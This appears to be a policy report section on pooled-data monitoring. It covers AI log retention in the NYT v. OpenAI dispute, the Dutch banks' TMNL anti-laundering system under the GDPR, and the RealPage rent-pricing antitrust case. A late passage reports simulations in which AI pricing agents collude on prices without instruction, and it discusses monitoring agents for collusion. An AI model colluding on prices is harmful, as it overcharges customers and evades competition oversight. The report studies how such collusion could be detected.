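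Both new systems should be able to detect an attack that one customer's employee, or a thief with stolen passwords, spreads over many sessions. Neither announcement says whether the software could connect activity at two different customers. If it can't, it would be little help with emergent harm, because each pharmacy chain would receive alerts only about its own agent, and an order for 130 packs is no reason for an alert.

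### Stored logs and the courts

Once a provider stores conversations, outsiders can demand them. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in late 2023 for training its models on the newspaper's articles without permission, and other publishers joined. The publishers asked for users' conversations to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced their journalism. The court ordered OpenAI to preserve its ChatGPT logs and produce a sample, even though the users had no part in the dispute.

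According to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*), the publishers first wanted 120 million logs and OpenAI negotiated this down to 20 million. OpenAI had argued that retrieving and anonymising the logs would be burdensome and would threaten users' privacy. The sample it handed over in December 2025 was so heavily redacted that the court reportedly called it unusable. Removing private details from conversations can also remove what an investigator needs.

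In July 2026 the publishers asked the judge to penalise OpenAI for hiding and destroying evidence (ABC News, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). They allege that it deleted billions of ChatGPT's answers despite the order to preserve them. Citing an OpenAI engineer's testimony, they also allege that the company had already assembled about 78 million anonymised conversations for its own analysis. If so, OpenAI's internal collection became an argument for giving outsiders more conversations. The case was still awaiting a ruling in November (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

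A short retention period limits how much a court can obtain, but only until the court orders the company to stop deleting data. Anthropic's 30-day rule exempts data that the law requires the company to keep. If the logs were stored in a customer's own cloud account, a court could order the customer to produce them.

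## Five Dutch banks that pooled their payment data, and European privacy law

Banks had the problem of split records long before AI providers did. European law requires every bank to check its customers' payments for signs of money laundering, but a launderer with accounts at several banks leaves only part of the trail at each. In July 2020 ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank founded a company, Transactie Monitoring Nederland (TMNL), to search their combined payments. Four years later they decided to close it because they judged that a new European regulation ruled out the way it worked.

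The banks had good reason to try something new. In 2018 ING paid €775 million to settle prosecutors' claims that it had broken anti-laundering law for years, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Checking payments one bank at a time was also expensive and inaccurate. The Dutch banking association (NVB), in its brochure *Wetsvoorstel plan van aanpak witwassen*, put the cost of its members' anti-laundering work at €1.4 billion a year and the share of false alarms at 95 per cent. In 2021 the banks reported about 263,000 unusual transactions to the Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU), the government office that collects such reports. The FIU judged about 47,000 of them suspicious and passed them to investigators.

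### How TMNL searched the payments

TMNL monitored only business customers. Before sending it records, each bank replaced account numbers, company names and other identifying details with codes, a step called pseudonymisation. Only a customer's own bank could turn the code back into a name. An account needs the same code at every bank, because otherwise nobody could match a payment leaving one bank with its arrival at another.

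TMNL then joined the records and searched them for unusual patterns. *Dutch Banks Forge Ahead with Joint Transaction Monitoring* (Couvée, 2020) describes a design that would at first use fixed rules to look for things such as large cash deposits or frequent transfers to countries prone to illicit finance. The designers expected machine-learning models to take over more of the work later. When TMNL flagged a pattern, each bank involved would get an alert about its own customers only. Each bank would investigate and decide on its own whether to report to the FIU. It would not tell TMNL what it had found, in order to comply with privacy rules and avoid tipping off suspects.

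A hypothetical example illustrates what pooling payment data could add. A gang earns €24,000 a week in cash and controls three small businesses, each with a different bank. All three pay a cleaning-products wholesaler that the gang also controls, which has its account at Bank 1.

| Business | Bank | Cash paid in per week (€) | Sent on to the wholesaler (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snack bar | 1 | 8,000 | 7,500 |
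| Car wash | 2 | 8,000 | 7,500 |
| Nail salon | 3 | 8,000 | 7,500 |
| Total | | 24,000 | 22,500 |

If each bank investigated any small business that deposits more than €10,000 in cash a week, none of the three would be investigated. Bank 1 sees all three payments reach the wholesaler, but the snack bar's is the only one it knows started as cash, so the other two look like customers paying their bills.

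In the pooled records, one coded account receives €22,500 a week from three others, each of which sends on 94 per cent of the cash it takes in. A rule that detects this combination would flag all four accounts, but no bank could have applied it alone. Bank 1 would get an alert about the snack bar and the wholesaler, Bank 2 about the car wash and Bank 3 about the nail salon.

If the alert to Bank 2 names only the car wash, an analyst there will find €8,000 in cash, which the bank already considered normal, and may close the case. If the alert adds that two other cash businesses pay the same wholesaler, the analyst can investigate properly but has learned something about other banks' customers. Before TMNL began operating, Ropes & Gray raised how much an alert should reveal as an open question. The planners wanted compliance officers to be able to exchange the names of companies they suspected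 of belonging to a larger scheme, as far as privacy rules allowed.

Pooled data can also clear people of suspicion. The NVB gives the example of a market trader who has accounts at two banks and always deposits his cash at the first. One day the machine there is out of order, so he uses the second bank, which has never seen him deposit cash and starts asking questions. Pooled records would show that the deposit was normal for him. But the banks kept their own monitoring systems running alongside TMNL, so the second bank's system would still have raised an alert. The trader would have benefited only if TMNL had taken over the banks' monitoring, which Dutch law did not let them outsource.

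### What TMNL found

The most concrete result comes from a pilot the banks ran before founding the company, in which they pooled one year of payments. Jeroen Rijpkema, who managed the programme at the banking association, told Couvée that the analysis had exposed previously unknown criminal schemes. In some, smugglers brought cocaine into the Netherlands through companies that import fruit and vegetables from Latin America. Couvée's article doesn't give the number of schemes or mention any convictions.

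When the banks later argued for a wider mandate, their brochure gave figures for the alerts and reports from their separate systems but none for TMNL. Readers therefore can't tell from it how many alerts TMNL raised, what share gave a bank new information, or how many led to a report to the FIU. Siegers (2024) argues for more collaboration of this kind in *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands*, but he was on TMNL's staff when he wrote it.

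TMNL was also badly placed to measure its own success. If the banks kept the results of their investigations to themselves, as planned, TMNL could not learn which of its alerts were false. The banks and the FIU could have worked that out together, but even they would have struggled to say which launderers a single bank would have caught anyway a few months later.

Evidence from similar schemes is not much better. U4's *Public-private partnerships for financial information sharing* notes a lack of independent assessments. Its best figure is for JMLIT+, a British partnership. Between 2015 and 2025, JMLIT+ reportedly identified 10,700 suspicious accounts that law enforcement had not known about, though the banks that held them may already have suspected some.

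### The GDPR's rules, applied to TMNL

In October 2022 the Dutch government sent parliament a bill that would have given joint monitoring its own legal basis and extended it to private customers. Most of the legal argument was about this bill. In a letter to the finance minister, *Nadere toelichting standpunten wetsvoorstel plan van aanpak witwassen* (2023), the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) explained its objections and applied the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to the plan.

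The GDPR requires a lawful basis for any use of personal data. Consent would not work, since launderers would refuse it. A legal obligation can be a basis, and banks must monitor their own customers, but the bill allowed them to join the shared system without requiring them to. The authority argued that legal obligation was therefore not a valid basis, and that an optional system can hardly be strictly necessary.

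A new law can provide a legal basis only if it is proportionate under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The authority asks first whether the measure can achieve its aim, then whether something less intrusive would work as well, and finally whether the intrusion is out of proportion to the aim. It doubted from the start that the measure could achieve its aim, because money laundering is international and TMNL could see only Dutch banks.

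Purpose limitation would have restricted the pooled records to fighting money laundering and terrorist financing, but the authority expected function creep, the gradual use of a data system for other purposes. It wrote that experience showed governments can later use a law with one specific purpose for others, such as enforcing sanctions or tax rules.

The data minimisation rule lets an organisation use only as much personal data as its purpose requires. This is hard to apply when searching for unknown patterns, because no one can say in advance which records will matter. The government's compromise was to exclude payments of less than €100 between private individuals. The NVB estimated that this would remove 60 to 70 per cent of the data otherwise eligible for joint monitoring. It opposed a higher limit because TMNL would then have less information about each customer's normal behaviour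 and raise more needless alerts. Small payments can also reveal connections in a criminal network that would otherwise be missed.

An organisation planning high-risk processing of personal data must first carry out a data protection impact assessment, which describes the risks to people and the measures to reduce those risks. If the risk would still be high with those measures in place, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing. In April 2021, nine months after the banks founded TMNL, a ministry note published by the Dutch senate proposed asking the banks to submit TMNL's existing activities for such a consultation.

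Article 22 of the GDPR limits fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. TMNL only sent alerts, which the banks' analysts then examined, and the revised bill explicitly excluded automated decisions. The authority doubted that this settled the matter, because an alert by itself can affect someone considerably. It cited a 2020 court ruling on SyRI, a Dutch government system that flagged people for possible welfare fraud.

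Pseudonymisation did not exempt TMNL from these rules either. The authority still regarded the coded records as personal data, and considered the coding a precaution that the GDPR required anyway. Coding makes a stolen database much less useful to a thief, but it does little to protect a customer whose bank receives an alert and looks up the name.

### Whether joint monitoring is mass surveillance

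The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens had opposed the plan since before TMNL existed. In March 2020 it advised the government to drop the proposal unless the government could resolve the objection that the intrusion was disproportionate (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2020). The government added the €100 limit and pseudonymisation, and restricted the system to the five largest banks for the time being. In January 2023 the authority told parliament that the result was still mass surveillance by private companies. It called the system a "banking dragnet" and compared it to frisking every payment.

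The authority's case rested partly on scale. The five banks had 90 per cent of the market, with some 35 million customers and 10 billion payments a year. A person's combined payments reveal a good deal about how they live, sometimes including their health, religion or politics. The system would have searched these records continuously and in real time, without prior suspicion. The authority considered storing them in one place an intrusion in itself, even if nobody ever looked at a particular customer's records.

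Very few of those payments are linked to laundering. The FIU judged 47,000 of them suspicious in 2021, or roughly one in 200,000. If a search caught all of these and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the rest, it would produce about a million false alarms, which would be about 95 per cent of its alerts. Pooling helps innocent customers only if the extra context greatly reduces that error rate.

The banks replied that they already had to monitor every payment, from one cent upwards. TMNL could not identify anyone, and no bank could see another's transactions. Mondaq's *Joint Approach To Money Laundering By Dutch Banks Under Fire!* (2024), an article by a compliance consultancy, claims that participating banks could access the pooled data, which contradicts the banks' account and the published design. The banks also argued that better detection would protect privacy, since a bank that raises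 fewer false alarms questions fewer customers.

Those questions can be intrusive. Privacy First (2022), a Dutch campaign group, described an ordinary check in which a single large bank investigated a historian over a payment of a few tens of euros for "nine photos of several Persia-related themes". The group saw such cases as a sign that leaving crime-fighting to banks had failed, and that giving them more data would make the problem worse.

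In *Nadere toelichting standpunten wetsvoorstel plan van aanpak witwassen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2023), the finance ministry responded by asking whether combining payment data to find chains across several banks would always be unlawful, whatever the safeguards. The authority did not say that it would. It accepted that a limit above €100 might make the scale proportionate, but said that choosing one was not its job and that even a much higher limit would not resolve its other objections.

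One of those was exclusion. The bill also obliged a bank to ask other banks about a higher-risk applicant's history. The NVB wanted this because a criminal rejected by one bank learns what to hide from the next. But a bank can also reject an innocent person by mistake, and every other bank could then reject them too. The right to a basic bank account would have offered little protection, since banks can refuse one on anti-laundering grounds.

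The banks and the authority agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about whether a search intrudes on the millions of people it clears. The banks thought the harm came from questioning innocent customers, while the authority thought it came from collecting the data. European law supports the authority, because the GDPR counts storage as processing. "Mass surveillance" is also a fair description of a system that would have continuously checked most of a country's payments without suspicion, though each bank was already doing this to its own customers. The banks' argument about false alarms might have been more persuasive if they had shown how many TMNL had prevented. Cryptographic methods that compute a joint result without pooling the records could have removed the central database, but they would still have searched everybody's payments.

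### Why the banks closed TMNL

An EU regulation, rather than the Dutch bill, led the banks to close TMNL. In early 2024 the EU's governments and parliament were completing a common Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, and the Dutch finance minister, Steven van Weyenberg, told the Dutch parliament that TMNL did not comply with it, according to Nextens. He had serious reservations about the new limits on sharing. O'Donoghue reports in *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* that the banks decided in July 2024 to wind TMNL down and look for a model that would fit the regulation. The regulation had just entered into force, and its main rules do not apply until 10 July 2027.

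PONT Data&Privacy's *This means new European law for 'progressive' money laundering approach* (2024) identifies two differences between the new law and the Dutch approach. The law requires supervisors to check a joint system before it starts, which TMNL could perhaps have arranged. It also lets banks share data only about customers linked to a higher risk, which was harder for TMNL to meet because it pooled data on every business customer to look for risks that the banks had not yet noticed. Birgit Snijder-Kuipers, a professor of anti-money-laundering law interviewed for the article, called this a political choice between more effective detection and better protection of privacy.

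### What Article 75 permits

Article 75 of the European Union's anti-money-laundering regulation allows "partnerships for information sharing". Their members can be banks, other businesses with anti-laundering duties, and public authorities. Members may exchange customers' identities, transactions, risk assessments and suspicions when strictly necessary for checking customers and reporting suspicious activity.

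Members can share information about a customer only if the customer falls into one of three groups. The first is people and companies whose behaviour European and national risk assessments associate with a higher risk. The second is customers in special situations listed in the regulation, such as having links to high-risk countries or holding a prominent public office. The third is customers about whom a bank needs more information to decide whether the risk is higher.

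This might be enough to catch the gang with the snack bar. The NVB says that sectors handling a lot of cash carry a high inherent risk. If the national risk assessment also rates them as high-risk, the three banks could share the payments of all three businesses and see that the money goes to the same wholesaler. They would not need the records of every florist and accountant in the country. But a gang that used three web-design firms, each with tidy invoices and no cash, would give no bank a reason to start sharing. Some of those firms could still be covered if the third group is read broadly, so much depends on how supervisors interpret it.

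| Stage | Main safeguards in Article 75 |
|---|---|
| Before the partnership starts | Supervisors verify its safeguards. Members complete an impact assessment and write policies on who may see what. |
| When members share information | They record every exchange and use measures such as pseudonymisation. Information generated by AI or other algorithms needs adequate human oversight. Sharing a suspicion already reported to an FIU needs that FIU's agreement. |
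| Before a bank acts against a customer | The bank makes its own assessment. If shared information contributed to a refusal, the bank records where it came from. |
| Afterwards | Members may pass the information on only in listed cases, such as a report to the FIU or a request from a court. Supervisors can demand an independent audit. |

Members who reach a suspicion together may send the FIU one joint report. They may not use the data commercially.

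Some of the safeguards create new stores of data. For five years after a customer relationship ends, members must keep unredacted copies of what they obtained through a partnership, and authorities can extend this by up to five more years. A bank that leaves a partnership therefore still holds other banks' information.

Customers will find it hard to object, because banks are not allowed to tell them about a suspicion or a report. Lagerwaard (2023), in *Financial surveillance and the role of the Financial Intelligence Unit*, asks whether authorities can ethically investigate people's transactions and share them abroad without ever notifying them. Article 75 doesn't resolve this question. In the audit and the prior check, a supervisor stands in for customers, who cannot complain about something they don't know about.

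In July 2026 the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA, announced that it would write guidelines on Article 75 with the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities. They planned to collect early views at an event later that year and hold a public consultation on a draft in the first half of 2027 (AMLA, 2026). The final guidelines may therefore arrive after the rules begin to apply. The board is helping to write them even though it advised the EU in March 2023 to leave data-sharing powers out of the regulation.

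The Dutch authority is also concerned about the national law that will implement the European package. Security Management's *AP kritisch op uitvoering nieuwe anti-witwaswet* reports that the authority considers the extra data collection and sharing justified only if the measures demonstrably work and protect privacy well enough. TMNL would be a poor precedent for showing that such measures work, because its results were either unpublished or not measured.

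### Which rules would bind an AI monitor

The GDPR would apply to any AI monitor in Europe that handled personal data, whatever harm it was meant to detect. Article 75 of the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation covers only money laundering and terrorist financing, so six pharmacy chains could not rely on it to share data.

Much of the data a monitor needs in the pharmacy case is not personal. The chains' orders describe companies, and a count of patients due for a pack identifies nobody if it is large enough. The GDPR would apply in full if the monitor opened individual prescriptions, which are health data and have extra protection. The GDPR would usually apply to AI agents' activity logs too, because these often record what an identifiable user asked for.

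A monitor that did read such records would need a lawful basis, and the argument over TMNL suggests that a voluntary scheme could not rely on legal obligation as that basis. The companies behind it might claim a legitimate interest in preventing shortages, which they would have to weigh against the rights of the people in the data. Otherwise they would need a new law that passed the proportionality test. Replacing names with codes would not exempt them from these requirements. They would probably also have to do an impact assessment, since the monitor would systematically track many people.

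Article 22 would matter most when the monitor acted on its findings. A patient could invoke the article if the monitor automatically refused their prescription. The article would probably not apply to a cap on a chain's weekly order, because that is a decision about a company, even though the cap would affect patients.

The anti-laundering regulation adds stricter conditions for a bank's AI monitor. The system could flag a customer, but a person would have to intervene meaningfully before the bank refused or closed an account or changed how closely it checked the customer. The customer could ask for an explanation and challenge the decision, except where it concerned a report to the FIU. Automated decisions may also use only data the bank obtained through its own customer checks. Another bank's records may not qualify, in which case an AI system could not base such decisions on pooled data.

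A rule that sharing must start from a higher-risk customer is poorly suited to detecting emergent harm. None of the six pharmacy agents did anything suspicious by ordering a few extra packs. Under an equivalent rule for medicines, the monitor would have had no grounds to compare their orders, even though the comparison would not have required patients' names.

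## RealPage: rent-setting software that saw rival landlords' data, and antitrust law

Pooled data can do harm even if nobody steals or leaks it. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and for years the software drew on confidential data from competing landlords. The US Justice Department sued in August 2024, alleging that this weakened competition and harmed renters. In May 2026 a court approved a settlement that limits how RealPage may use the data. Antitrust law restricts what competitors may learn from one another, even when the data identifies no one.

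### How the software set rents

Landlords use property management software, such as RealPage's OneSite, to collect rent, manage leases and track repairs. Two of RealPage's pricing products, YieldStar and AI Revenue Management, took data from such systems. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the data included rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. According to the American Antitrust Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for competition, the data also covered the rents tenants paid after discounts, which a rival could not learn from an advertisement, and RealPage updated it every night.

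RealPage first trained models on many landlords' records to predict how likely prospective tenants were to apply for an apartment and existing tenants were to renew. The software then applied those models to one building at a time and recommended a rent for each type of apartment. At this stage, which the settlement calls runtime operation, it also used competitors' data to work out the range of rents in the local market.

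The Justice Department objected that the software treated the bottom of that range as a limit but not the top. If rivals charged between $1,800 and $2,200 for a two-bedroom apartment, the software would not recommend less than $1,800, even for a building where demand was so weak that $1,700 would have been the best rent. But it could recommend more than $2,200 if demand was strong enough to support $2,300.

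Landlords could reject a recommendation, but the department alleged that RealPage made rejecting one slow and encouraged them to accept recommendations automatically. Managers reportedly accepted 80 to 90 per cent of recommendations.

### The lawsuit and RealPage's defence

The department alleged that landlords had broken the law by agreeing to share sensitive information through RealPage. It separately claimed that they had agreed to align their prices by using the software as RealPage designed it. It also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for this software, arguing that other suppliers could not compete without collecting similar data. In January 2025 the department added six large property managers to the case.

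As evidence of alignment, the department cited RealPage and landlords' saying that a rising tide lifts all ships. It also alleged that competing landlords discussed pricing strategies at RealPage's user meetings. According to ProPublica, prosecutors said that one landlord began raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25 per cent within 11 months. This example does not show how much rents would have risen without the software.

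RealPage settled without admitting wrongdoing. Its lawyer, Stephen Weissman, told ProPublica that the company's use of data had led to "lower rents, less vacancies, and more procompetitive effects". RealPage has also said that landlords are free to ignore its advice, and that it used aggregated, anonymised rents to estimate how strongly demand responds to a price change. It says supply and demand inside a building matter much more than a competitor's rents. If so, the software should work almost as well without competitors' data.

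### How much rents rose

Pricing software can raise rents without any coordination, by detecting increases in demand sooner. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, tried to separate this effect from coordination. They used annual rents and occupancy from 50 US metropolitan areas between 2005 and 2019, covering 37,216 buildings by 2019. They searched archived industry surveys, press releases and social media to find out which management companies had adopted pricing software and when.

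Researchers first compared buildings that used the software with similar nearby buildings that did not. The users charged lower rents and filled more apartments during the recession of 2008 to 2010, but charged higher rents and filled fewer during the recovery of 2014 to 2016. The recession result supports part of RealPage's defence, since software that only pushed rents up would not have produced it.

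Calder-Wang and Kim then compared neighbourhoods and found that where more buildings used the same software, its users charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. Faster reactions to demand cannot explain this alone, because they should move rents and occupancy in the same direction. But differences in costs between neighbourhoods might, so the researchers also built a model of renters' choices in ten cities to test whether each landlord set rents as if to maximise its own profit or the combined profit of all landlords using the same software.

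In a hypothetical example, a building has 100 tenants who each pay $1,500 a month. If the landlord raises the rent by $50, five tenants leave, and three of them move into empty apartments across the road.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First building's monthly rent | $150,000 | $147,250 | −$2,750 |
| Extra monthly rent across the road | $0 | $4,500 | +$4,500 |
| Combined | $150,000 | $151,750 | +$1,750 |

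A landlord acting alone would not raise the rent, but software that maximised the two buildings' combined profit would recommend the increase to the first landlord and could do the same for the second.

The test favoured the explanation that landlords using the same software set rents for their combined profit, but not that landlords using different software did so. Calder-Wang and Kim estimated that this pricing raised rents by an average of $25 a month per apartment in 2019. Across the 4.2 million apartments they believe were affected, that is about $1.3 billion a year, though their paper gives about $1.5 billion. In slides for a conference six days later, they put the increase at $53 a month. Both estimates are of an increase, but its size is less certain.

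In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers published a higher estimate of the cost, at $70 a month for each apartment in buildings that use pricing algorithms and more than $3.8 billion for 2023 (NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*). This estimate does not independently confirm the first, because the Council took its figures for renters' sensitivity to price from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's work (*Appendix for CEA Issue Brief*, 2024).

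Neither estimate proves collusion. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the algorithms, and their data ends before RealPage launched AI Revenue Management in 2020. Better information can also change rents even when each landlord acts independently. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (2026), Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues are developing a method to identify rents that are higher than shared information alone can explain.

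### What the settlement allows

The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets different limits for different uses of other landlords' non-public data.

| Use of the data | Limit |
|---|---|
| Recommending a rent for a particular building | Banned, with a few exceptions |
| Training models | Data must be at least 12 months old and not from a lease still in force |
| Geographic detail in training | Nationwide only, or statewide for three existing models |
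| Showing the data to other landlords in pricing software | Banned "regardless of form, aggregation, anonymization, or age", apart from some old survey data |
| Gathering new data for pricing by calling or surveying landlords | Banned |

The department chose 12 months because that is the most common lease length in the United States, and only about 7 per cent of leases are longer. The settlement also excludes active leases, because last year's rent may still be current if the lease has not ended. It treats a database copy at least 16 months old as containing no active leases. The department accepted statewide detail because states tend to be larger than the local markets in which landlords compete. Even when the data meets these conditions, RealPage can train only one of its models on other landlords' rents.

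There are exceptions for recommending rents. If a building has less than two years of records and its owner has no comparable building, RealPage may use data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area. It may also use surveys from before October 2024.

RealPage must also change its software. If it lets recommendations exceed the top of the market range, it must let them fall below the bottom to the same extent. It must not reward landlords for accepting recommendations or make recommendations harder to reject.

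The American Antitrust Institute points out that the settlement restricts how RealPage uses customers' data but lets it keep collecting much of it. The institute also fears that landlords could get around the limits by entering what they know about their rivals. It says RealPage may use such information both to train models and to recommend rents. The judgment bans using it for training but does not clearly ban using it to recommend rents. In a city with a handful of large landlords, one of them could gather its rivals' plans and enter them all.

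The institute also warned that RealPage could read the ban on using rivals' data as protecting only landlords who do not license its pricing software. That reading would defeat the purpose of the settlement and contradict the department's explanation that a recommendation may use only the owner's non-public data and public information. The department answered eight public comments in May 2026 and continued to support the settlement (Department of Justice's *Response to Public Comments* (2026)).

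The judge approved the settlement later that month (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). It lasts seven years, though the department can end it after four, and RealPage pays no damages. North Carolina's own case against the company was still active after the approval, according to WSOC-TV.

### Why sharing information can be illegal without a price agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to share information can violate it. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes had told one another, on request, the latest price they had charged or quoted to a customer. They had not agreed to charge the same price, but the Supreme Court found the exchange unlawful because it had stabilised prices. In *United States v. United States Gypsum*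 (1978), a case about plasterboard, the court said such exchanges are not automatically illegal, because some make markets more competitive. Courts therefore look at how the market works and what the companies shared.

Secrecy helps buyers because it makes a discount worth offering. Suppose two landlords advertise apartments at $2,000 a month, and one quietly offers new tenants a free month, which is worth about $167 a month over a year. If the other landlord finds out the next morning, it can match the offer and the first gains few tenants, but if it finds out a year later, the first has had a year of extra tenants. This is also why colluding companies need to observe one another. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) explains that a group that has agreed to keep prices high can survive only if its members can detect and punish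 cheating.

Averaging hides a discount like this only if it covers enough buildings. In an average of 50 similar buildings, the $167 discount would lower the figure by only $3.33, and nobody could tell which landlord had made it. In an average of two, each landlord could use its own rent to work out the other's.

Public information is usually safer because customers can use it too. A renter who sees every landlord's asking price can pick the cheapest. But some public announcements can still do harm. Idowu and colleagues describe a European case in which container shipping companies publicly announced future price rises, which let them signal their intentions to one another. The European Commission had them stop publishing non-binding price intentions.

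Competitors can also coordinate without contacting one another, through a company that deals with all of them, such as a supplier or a software firm. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the company as the hub and the competitors as the spokes. US courts generally also require a "rim", an agreement or understanding that connects the competitors, because without one they have only signed separate contracts with the same company. The Justice Department argued that landlords gave RealPage their data knowing that it would inform rivals' prices, and benefited from their rivals' data in return.

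Using the same pricing software as a competitor is not enough by itself to violate antitrust law. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same software. The plaintiffs did not allege on appeal that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data. The American Antitrust Institute argues that common pricing rules can do harm even without pooled data. If software recommended a 20 per cent increase to every landlord in a city, each could raise rents by 10 per cent in the expectation that the others would raise theirs too, and limits on data would not prevent this.

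### The safety zone and its withdrawal

For years US companies had a numerical test for sharing data safely. It came from guidance on health care that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 1996, but companies in other industries relied on it too. Unless there were extraordinary circumstances, the agencies would not challenge a survey of prices or wages that met these conditions:

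- A third party, such as a trade association, ran the survey.
- The data was more than three months old.
- At least five providers contributed to each published statistic, and none accounted for more than 25 per cent of it by weight.
- Readers could not work out what any one provider charged or paid.

RealPage would have failed the test because it used current data. If the same test applied to orders, the hypothetical monitor of six pharmacy chains would fail for the same reason. It would pass on the number of contributors and on the largest share, since B's order of 140 packs out of 780 was only 18 per cent of the total. But if the monitor waited until the figures were three months old, the shortage would be long over.

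The Justice Department withdrew the guidance in February 2023 and the FTC followed in July. The department considered it outdated and too permissive about information sharing. Doha Mekki, then a senior antitrust official, warned that pricing algorithms might make even old or aggregated data useful to competitors. Companies could no longer rely on passing the test after the withdrawal, though not every survey became illegal.

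The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors give no equivalent numbers. They treat some exchanges, such as telling rivals about planned prices, as unlawful by their nature, so an authority doesn't have to prove that prices rose. Even a one-way disclosure can break the law if a competitor accepts it. The guidelines also warn that companies can exchange information indirectly by feeding it into a shared pricing algorithm.

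The Commission says that information may count as historical if its age is several times the length of the industry's usual pricing cycle or contract. A 12-month-old rent is only one lease old, so it might still be sensitive under that approach. The RealPage settlement is more permissive about age, though only for training models.

In December 2024 the two US agencies also withdrew their broader guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors, and in February 2026 they opened an inquiry into possible replacements. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment for Guidance* (2026) asked which new technologies and business models needed guidance, and gave algorithmic pricing and data sharing as examples. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, complained that the withdrawal had left millions of businesses "in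 the dark". The comment period closed on 24 April. The uncertainty also affects AI companies that want to share information about threats, and an antitrust exemption has been proposed for such sharing.

In July 2026 the Department of Justice proposed a settlement with Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments and was one of the six property managers in the case. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) says that Willow Bridge's own pricing software may not use other companies' non-public data, even to train models. The company also may not pool data from the different owners whose buildings it manages. The same limits apply to any pricing software it buys from someone else. These terms bind only Willow Bridge, but they suggest that a 12-month delay is not a general safe harbour.

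### Watching pricing agents for collusion

Pricing agents may collude even if no one tells them to. Idowu and colleagues cite simulations in which learning algorithms competing to sell a product settled on prices above the competitive level without communicating. The operator of an online marketplace deals with every seller, so it could notice such collusion if it had the monitoring data that Reid and colleagues would require companies to share.

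Four sellers might use AI agents to price the same phone charger, which each seller buys for $15 and sells for $20. If all four prices rise to $24 over two weeks, everyone can see the increase, but the prices don't show whether anything is wrong. If the wholesale price has risen to $19, each seller still earns $5 per charger and the increase is innocent. If it is still $15, each seller's margin has risen to $9 and the operator has a reason to investigate.

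The operator needs the sellers' current costs to tell the difference. To find out how the agents reached $24, it may also need logs that show whether one agent cut its price and the others retaliated. These costs and logs are recent, detailed and non-public information about each competitor, which is the most dangerous kind for the sellers to share with one another. If the operator had to wait until the data was 12 months old, customers could overpay by $4 a charger for a year before the operator noticed. Averages would reveal less about each seller, but the operator could not use them to see which agent moved first.

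The operator can avoid most of this conflict by reporting only to a competition authority and telling the sellers nothing. Information exchange harms competition when competitors learn something that changes how they compete. If data goes only from each seller to the monitor and then to the authority, no seller learns when a rival cuts its price. Authorities already monitor some markets this way. According to Idowu and colleagues, electricity regulators routinely search bids and prices for signs that generators are holding back capacity together.

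The RealPage settlement sets up a similar one-way flow of information. A court-appointed monitor can inspect the company's code, records and model training, and reports every year to the Justice Department. The findings must stay within the executive branch unless the government needs them in legal proceedings or the law requires disclosure. RealPage pays for the monitor but does not choose it. The monitor checks one company's compliance rather than searching a whole market, but the arrangement shows that US antitrust enforcers accept close access to sensitive data when the results do not go back to competitors.

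A marketplace operator is less independent, because it may earn a commission on each sale and so can benefit from higher prices. Some operators also sell their own products and compete with the businesses they would monitor. In 2022 Amazon promised the European Commission that its retail business would not use non-public data from independent sellers on its marketplace. An operator with its own shop would need at least that separation, and preferably an outside auditor to check it. A promise about how data will be used may not be enough. In RealPage's case, landlords' records of leases and rent payments became inputs for their competitors' prices.

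The monitor can also leak information by acting on what it finds. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation in which a penalty for pricing above the market average sharply reduced collusion. If sellers negotiated prices privately, an agent could infer from each penalty that its rivals were charging less on average, and after enough penalties it could estimate the average. Such a penalty would reveal little in a marketplace where prices were already public.

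Publishing the data can backfire even when a competition authority does it. In 1993 the Danish authority began publishing individual companies' prices for ready-mixed concrete, hoping that buyers would use them to bargain. Average prices rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year, as Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard reported in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination? A Concrete Case* (1997). They concluded that prices most likely rose because the figures helped the producers coordinate.

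Reporting only to an authority works against collusion because the authority can investigate and impose fines later. It would not help the six pharmacy chains, whose patients need their medicine that week. A monitor that sends each chain a limit on its order is advising competitors, and if the chains had set it up themselves and agreed to obey it, they would be rivals agreeing on how much each may buy. A court might accept that in a genuine shortage, but the chains could not count on it. The wholesaler could more safely ration its own stock, using patient counts that each chain sends only to the wholesaler.

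## AI companies that share threat information, and the proposed antitrust exemption

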